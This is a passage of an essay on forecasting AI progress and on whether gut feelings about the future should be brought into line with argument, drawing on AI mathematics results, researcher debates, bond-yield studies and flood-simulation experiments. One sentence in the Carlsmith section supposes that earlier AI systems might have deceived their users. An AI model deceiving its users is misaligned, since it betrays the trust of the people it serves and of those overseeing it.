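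Changing the threshold is therefore legitimate when a person has learned that the old sign meant less than they thought, and they are easier to believe if they said so before the sign appeared. Wiblin did so in July, two months before the Navier–Stokes proof, when he said he would assume that AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics and would watch its performance at messy real-world work. He had also been slightly surprised that it hadn't already achieved more in mathematics. Sceptics who say that mathematics was never a good test only after AI has passed it are harder to believe.

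Aaronson's memory of 2006 may also be too neat, because he is reconstructing what his colleagues would have agreed to while knowing which of their imagined warning signs came true. Still, his gut expectation does seem to have shifted. He writes that he feels the shift in the pit of his stomach when he puts his children to bed.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner on 19 November 2026 at which a guest asked whether AI was still several years from proving the hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He replied that nobody should be sure of that any more. The next morning he woke to the news that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had proved it using the company's models, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code. Aaronson's nine-year-old son wasn't even surprised. Forecasts should change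 because the proof came in 2026, when well-informed people could still expect to wait for years. The fact that the news came the morning after the dinner adds no information.

A few days before, Aaronson had told his wife that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months. She said they should still fix the leak in the house. The repair made sense whether or not the forecast was correct, because a leak does its damage within weeks.

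### From theorems to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for much of 2025 that AI lacked basic abilities to learn on the job. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

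Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. He recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they struggled with school competitions, in 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that models should improve at AI research in the same way. In both fields a computer can often check whether an attempt has worked, which lets a model practise and search on a huge scale. AI research may even suit such a model better, because an AI company will use a training method that produces a better model even if nobody knows why it works, whereas mathematicians mostly want to understand, and a proof nobody can follow only partly gives them that.

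Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who observes that AI shows little sign of asking deep new questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Problem without that ability. He adds that much progress in AI has come from combining known ideas. A researcher friend has told him how somebody could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

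Success at proofs is good evidence that AI can find solutions that are quick to check, but weaker evidence about research in which each check is slow. A computer can check a proof quickly, while finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take weeks on expensive hardware. Wiblin points out that if experiments are the bottleneck, a company could replace all its researchers with AI and perhaps only double its rate of progress.

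Other critics said that the hard part is choosing what to measure. One argued that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into targets a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests several possible targets, including how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. He grants that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but claims that a narrow talent for AI research would be enough, because it would produce the more general systems that come next.

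### Why some forecasts remain long

Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, doubts that last step. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he suggests that researchers who expect AI to surpass them are generalising from how good it has become at engineering. He agrees that AI will be superhuman at running huge computing clusters within a few years, and finds it reasonable that it will automate much of the research into the first stage of training within two or three years. He expects this to make experiments easier and models cheaper, but does not expect the models to become "dramatically different in nature". He thinks they might gain no economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

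Patel would reply that better learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for images and much else. But this is only one example, so it doesn't show how often methods generalise, and Wiblin says that outsiders still have little idea how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on tasks that can't be checked.

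Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about whether AI could improve itself very rapidly using a fixed supply of computer chips. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that such rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

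Their forecasts are closer than the gap of eleven years or more between their central dates suggests. One observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 would take Erdil from 20% to even odds, and the booster catch illustration used a ratio of 5. If an explosion would also bring full automation, Erdil's two figures imply a 20% chance of full automation in the next two years and about a 30% chance that it comes in the eleven years after that. He seems to think that either the feedback will start soon or progress will be much slower, which a single median date doesn't show. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought.

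### What bond yields can show

Forecasters risk little but their reputations, so economists have looked for evidence of belief in financial markets. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains that they also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone, because they would not live to use the money. Either belief should raise inflation-adjusted yields on long-term bonds, because governments must pay more interest to borrow from people who want to save less.

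*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields moved around major AI model releases. The current version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released such models. Yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks.

They also used a Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive. It moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13, so the direction of its revisions was hard to predict. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. A comparison with random dates put the probability of so large a movement by chance at less than 1% within 15 trading days either side of those releases, and at 4% within 30. A second test, which makes different assumptions, gave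 3% and 12%. The result also loses statistical significance if certain pairs or trios of dates are left out.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, answered the title's question "No". On the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. But the model implies that the average release cut expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. If the effects added up, 30 releases would have cut it by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe for an economy that usually grows by two or three per cent a year.

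Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields. The gains may go mostly to rich shareholders, who save much of the money and so bid up the price of safe bonds. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, an idea that *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* develops. In either case, the fall in yields would be a sign of optimism. Changes in yields therefore suggest that investors react to AI news, but they can't show whether investors became more hopeful. Yields could also stay flat despite large changes in belief if the effects cancelled out.

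They also cannot show what any investor is prepared for. A fund manager may buy bonds on the basis of an economic model, yet still choose a thirty-year mortgage and a school for the children as if nothing were going to change.

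## Should gut expectation be brought into line with argument, and can it be?

A fund manager who trades on one view of the future and chooses a mortgage on another could remove the mismatch by trying to feel what the economic model predicts, or by taking the lack of feeling as a reason to doubt the model. Writers on this choice disagree, partly because they worry about different mistakes.

### Trusting the later self

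Carlsmith usually prefers to change the feeling. He expects that a very capable machine would frighten him, and he trusts that future reaction over his present one because he will have seen more by then. He also thinks that being close to something helps people grasp what a word like "superintelligence" means. Carlsmith writes that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is.

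Fear of flying is his exception. A nervous passenger is just as frightened on a flight that will land safely as on one that will crash, so the fear has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk, on the plane or beforehand. This suggests a general test for any feeling a person expects to have later, which is to ask whether it would be weaker if the danger weren't real.

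Carlsmith's case only partly passes this test. A machine that outdid people at science and persuasion would probably alarm him whether or not it was safe, because he would be reacting mostly to its abilities. His fear would be good evidence that AI had become powerful, but weaker evidence that it would cause a catastrophe. By then he would also know whether earlier systems had deceived their users, and that knowledge is a better reason than his fear to defer to his later self.

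He accepts that deference has to work in both directions. If he meets the machine and finds it less frightening than he expected, his earlier self was probably missing something. But calm can also mislead, because people get used to things quickly. He imagines someone at home watching an AI do what they once dreaded. They still have back pain and live in the same apartment, so they decide this can't be what they were afraid of.

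### A defence against clever arguments

Scott Alexander describes a different mistake, which is believing an argument because it is persuasive. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until he read the replies to them and was persuaded again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood can't, for instance, recall both the loss of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe, and doesn't change his mind even when somebody shows him a brilliant argument against it that he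 agrees makes sense.

Bayes' rule supports Alexander. Suppose he gives a strange theory a 1% chance, and a gifted advocate could make 90% of true theories and 90% of false ones sound convincing to him. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should stay at 1%. If he knew the subject well enough that the advocate could convince him of only 9% of false theories, the ratio would be 10, and a convincing case should raise his credence to about 9%. So how far an argument should move someone depends on how well they can spot bad arguments on that subject. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people are right to refuse any conclusion that sounds weird, because otherwise swindlers could talk them into anything.

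In *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, Phil Goetz (2009) compares this refusal to immunity. As a child he heard missionaries describe converts who had read the Bible for the first time and prayed on the assumption that God would do what they asked. People who grow up in a religion, by contrast, learn which parts they can ignore. Goetz thinks every culture has dangerous ideas and blind spots, often illogical ones, that stop people from acting on those ideas. Someone who learns to reason consistently may lose the blind spots and keep the ideas. He suggests that people who find their own conclusion repulsive should treat the feeling as a warning.

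A reader replied that converts choose their religion, so they are likely to be more zealous from the start. A bigger difficulty is that the value of a gut defence against acting on an argument depends on the behaviour it preserves. In Goetz's own account of American history, Americans professed for generations that all people were equal, but a large blind spot kept them from freeing their slaves. It protected slaveholders from the consequences of their stated belief, at the expense of everyone they enslaved.

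Anna Salamon (2010), in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, collects further cases of people whose theories made them act worse. Some of her friends were so literal about honesty that they turned down jobs requiring a loyalty oath and wouldn't click "agree" on the terms of a video game. A reader of the essay described joining a multi-level marketing company after a chain of reasoning that was "all very logical", and losing a year and most of their friends. Salamon thinks most people avoid such disasters by compartmentalizing, or keeping what they profess apart from what guides their actions. If they stopped, many would look mad. One might bet their life savings on an election because they felt "99% confident" of the result. If such claims are true only 90% of the time, someone who stakes everything on five of them in a row has a 41% chance of ruin.

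Another reader objected that several of her examples, such as religious wars, show people putting ideals above personal gain, which has little to do with reasoning. That objection doesn't apply to the election bet, because the gambler's only mistake is a badly calibrated estimate.

All these warnings concern whether to accept an argument in the first place. The petrol-station owner who puts an 80% chance on electric cars should already have allowed for the possibility that the industry's case is clever but wrong. If she then ignores the 80% in her plans because clever cases can mislead, she has counted the same doubt twice. She could reasonably lower the number or plan around it.

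### What the gut has had practice with

Salamon doesn't think that either argument or gut expectation deserves trust on every subject. A person who is afraid in a supposedly haunted house has sound abstract beliefs and a foolish fear. When a communist gets a sinking feeling on a tour of Stalin's Russia, the feeling is sound and the abstract beliefs are wrong. She recommends checking the track record of each on the subject at hand, and treating an unreliable one like a friend who is often wrong, whose advice is harmless once you know his weaknesses. She concedes in a footnote that, according to some studies, people can't simply discount a source in this way, but she expects the effort to help somewhat.

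The reliability of a gut feeling depends largely on whether experience has ever corrected it. Most adults have dealt with thousands of people and found out which offers went bad, so their unease about a persuasive stranger deserves attention even when they can't say what is wrong. Nobody has had comparable practice with a technology that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith makes the same point about death. A person's gut feeling that they won't die is hardly evidence, and he questions whether it reflects current research on longevity. Someone can therefore have good reason to heed their suspicion of a forecaster but little reason to heed their calm about the prediction. The two are easy to confuse because both feel like doubt about the forecast.

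Correcting a gut expectation doesn't always work, either. A passenger who feels at every take-off that there is a 10% chance of crashing should expect about five crashes in fifty flights, but can land safely all fifty times and still dread the next flight.

The station owner has dealt with customers for thirty years, so if her gut feeling is that her regulars wouldn't wait half an hour for a charge, she should take that seriously. But the fuel didn't change in that time, so her feeling that people will always need petrol has never been tested.

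### Making the outcome vivid

If someone decides that their gut expectation is wrong, the most obvious remedy is to imagine the outcome in detail, with a date and a place. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) proposes that this might help because people can follow a connected sequence of events in thought, while a bare projection or a distant target can be easy to understand but hard to imagine living through. This is a theory, but researchers who study flooding have tested something close to it.

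Fujimi, Kochiyama and colleagues recruited 1,000 residents of flood-prone Osaka for *Virtual Flood Experience Enhances Preparedness Through Emotional and Neural Engagement* (2026). About a quarter watched nine silent computer-generated videos of a flood in the city's streets, shown from the viewpoint of someone standing there. Another quarter looked at official flood maps. The researchers had worked with seven experts to make the videos match the flooding predicted on the maps, so the two groups saw roughly the same forecast in different forms. The rest saw the same streets in sunshine or the same maps without the flood markings.

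The videos frightened people much more than the maps did. On a scale from 1 to 4, average fear was 3.09 after the videos and 2.22 after the maps. A random viewer of the videos would be more afraid than a random reader of the maps about 81% of the time. The difference was much smaller for intentions to prepare, such as by packing an emergency bag or buying insurance. These rose by 0.45 points on a six-point scale after the videos and by 0.27 after the maps. A random video viewer's intentions would have risen more than a random map reader's only about 56% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a flood was to damage their homes or how worried they were about it.

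Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2022), in *After the virtual flood*, used a virtual-reality headset to show 108 people in the Netherlands a simulated flood. Participants stacked sixteen sandbags against a window, watched rubbish bins float down the street, then explored the neighbours' flooded living room by torchlight. Afterwards they played a game in which they owned a house for 25 years, with a 1% chance of flooding each year, and could pay to reduce the damage. Of these participants, 14% spent nothing on protection, compared with 25% of 276 people who played online without seeing the flood.

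The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and those who came to the laboratory during the pandemic were slightly more willing to take risks than those who took part online. Four weeks later, 78 of the laboratory group played again, and their spending no longer differed significantly from that of the online group. They also reported no more flood protection in their real homes than before. The experience may have reassured some people, since about 44% of participants found the flood less severe than they had expected, and they tended to spend less in the game.

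In both studies, the simulations failed to make people more worried about a flood in their own homes. That worry is closer to gut expectation than the fear Fujimi and colleagues asked about seconds after each video, which might have been a reaction to the pictures alone.

Simulated disasters may do better when people can act at once. Mol and colleagues describe an experiment, reported in *Playing with fire* (2020), in which people who went through a virtual kitchen fire did more to prevent a real one than people who read instructions. One measure was whether participants would spend their attendance payment on a fire blanket. Repeating the experience may not make the effect last. In *Bridging the Awareness–Action Gap in Disaster Preparedness* (2026), nursing students who had trained in virtual disasters said they became more aware of the danger but didn't change what they did, and felt less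 urgency as the exposures went on.

### How imagining distorts a forecast

The main hazard of imagining an outcome is that it can make the outcome seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, though neither group had learned anything about the voters. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

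A second experiment had a mixed result. Ninety-three students each imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups predicted similar numbers of wins. Other researchers later found the effect with personal events, including committing a crime, winning a prize and catching a disease.

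In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested how repeatedly imagining a future event affects how plausible it seems. Thirty students each listed people, places and objects they knew. The researchers combined these at random, and for each combination the students invented an event that might happen within five years and would leave them feeling good, bad or neither. The next day they imagined half the events four times and the other half once, then rated each event's plausibility from 1 to 5.

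| Kind of event | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise for neutral events was small enough to be chance, but the other two rises were not. Those ratings rose even though the events were random combinations of a friend, a place and an object, which can't contain evidence about the future. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in emotional arousal. A brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), again found higher plausibility ratings for events that people had imagined more often, 2.93 against 2.60.

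Repetition also erased a distinction that may have been sensible. At first the students rated negative events less plausible than neutral ones. The researchers asked half of the students about their lives in general, and this half expected 18% of their experiences over the next five years to be negative and 44% to be neutral. After four rounds of imagining, the students rated negative and neutral events about equally plausible.

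The students rated plausibility rather than probability, so these figures don't show how far an 8% forecast would move. The virtual flood better shows the danger to a forecast. Before the simulation, participants expected a flood at their homes to be 2.7 metres deep on average, while government maps showed about one metre. Afterwards they expected slightly deeper water and thought a flood more likely, though the simulation contained no information about how often Dutch rivers flood.

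Someone who wants to imagine an outcome vividly should therefore write down their credence first, and change it afterwards only if they can name something they learned, such as an obstacle they had overlooked. They could also imagine the opposite outcome in equal detail. The station owner could picture her forecourt full of chargers on a particular morning in 2036, then full of petrol cars on the same morning. If both outcomes come to seem more plausible to her, she has less reason to move her forecast towards either.

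### Questions, bets, plans and contact

She can use the same two pictures to check her gut expectation. If the petrol cars look like an ordinary morning and the chargers surprise her, her gut expectation still lags behind her 80% estimate. Salamon recommends this kind of exercise, in which people notice what they wordlessly expect, ask why, then visualise the evidence against it and see whether the expectation shifts. Her advice is based on experience and argument rather than experiments, but the exercise takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to dwell on a disaster.

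It can also show that a person has no picture of the future. Carlsmith had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for years without imagining a cleverer version of it. He thinks he had assumed that the real future had to be unlike anything in science fiction, and so had not pictured it.

Betting is supposed to make a forecast matter to the person who holds it. One large bet does this poorly, for the reason Salamon's election gambler illustrates. A long series of small bets on near-term questions is more promising, because each loss corrects the bettor's gut expectations on a subject where they have had little practice. Carlsmith knew people who saw early how fast language models would improve and bet on it. Perhaps betting sharpened their expectations, but they may well have bet because they already felt sure.

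Using a technology provides real information that imagining it does not. Carlsmith's gut expectation and Karpathy's stated opinion of AI both shifted after they tried newer models. If the station owner borrowed an electric car for a week, she would find out how often she needed to charge it and might also stop thinking of it as a gadget. But she would be testing this year's car, and her forecast is about cars ten years from now. People also get used to things through contact with them, so a tool that startles someone in the first week may seem unremarkable by the tenth.

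Planning as if a forecast were true can succeed even if the person's feelings never change. Someone who waits for the forecast to feel real before planning may not start until the event happens. If Gendler is right that some gut reactions are habits, repeatedly acting on the forecast might eventually retrain them.

### What it can cost to feel it

Some people succeed in changing their gut expectations and regret it. In 2023 a student named Nathan responded to Carlsmith's essay with *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*. About six months earlier, he had accepted on a gut level that he would die, probably well before he wished to. Over the same period, his stated beliefs about advanced AI and the risk that it would kill everyone became gut beliefs too. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off his exams and neglected the university charity group he was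 supposed to run. He also began to care less about helping other people and more about his own survival.

Nathan did examine the arguments about AI more closely, and he thought his opinions on it had improved a little. But he judged that overall he had come to think less clearly and had become worse at forming true beliefs. If he is right, this counts against Carlsmith, whose reason for bringing the gut into line with argument was to see the situation more accurately.

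This is one person's account, and because the two realisations came together, nobody can tell how much of the harm came from thinking about AI and how much from thinking about death. Nathan also says other people might fare better, because he had other troubles at the time and a history of ruminative obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person can't stop turning over distressing thoughts. He advises others with that condition to leave unpleasant beliefs at the level of intellect. Szpunar and Schacter note that people with anxiety disorders already form unusually vivid images of bad futures, and that imagining those futures repeatedly could make them seem more plausible. The exercise could therefore harm such a person's health and make their forecast less accurate.

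Carlsmith had himself warned that making horrible things vivid isn't always productive, and that staying motivated and avoiding depression is "a separate art" from getting one's beliefs right. He repeated the distinction in his reply to Nathan and said that both matter. Another reader knew of several people harmed by pessimism about AI and could see no good advice to give them. It seemed wrong to this reader either to tell people to avoid gloomy conclusions for their health or to urge them to feel the full weight of those conclusions.

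Nathan answered that nobody needs to change their beliefs. He had always been good at acting on things he believed but didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. He suggested that people who can do this should not try to change what they feel. Weber's argument that worry moves people to act applies best to everyone else, who may need some feeling to get started. Feeling may also help with decisions nobody planned for, since a plan covers only the situations its author thought of.

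Acting on a belief also means acting on how strong it actually is, and a vivid feeling can obscure that. Suppose the station owner would gain £100,000 by buying new tanks if petrol lasts and lose £150,000 if it doesn't. Leasing them for a few years would gain her £40,000 or lose her £5,000. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that electric cars will replace petrol, buying loses £100,000 on average and leasing gains £4,000. If she felt certain that petrol was finished, she would do neither and give up that average gain of £4,000. She can work this out and sign the lease even if she still can't picture the forecourt without its pumps.
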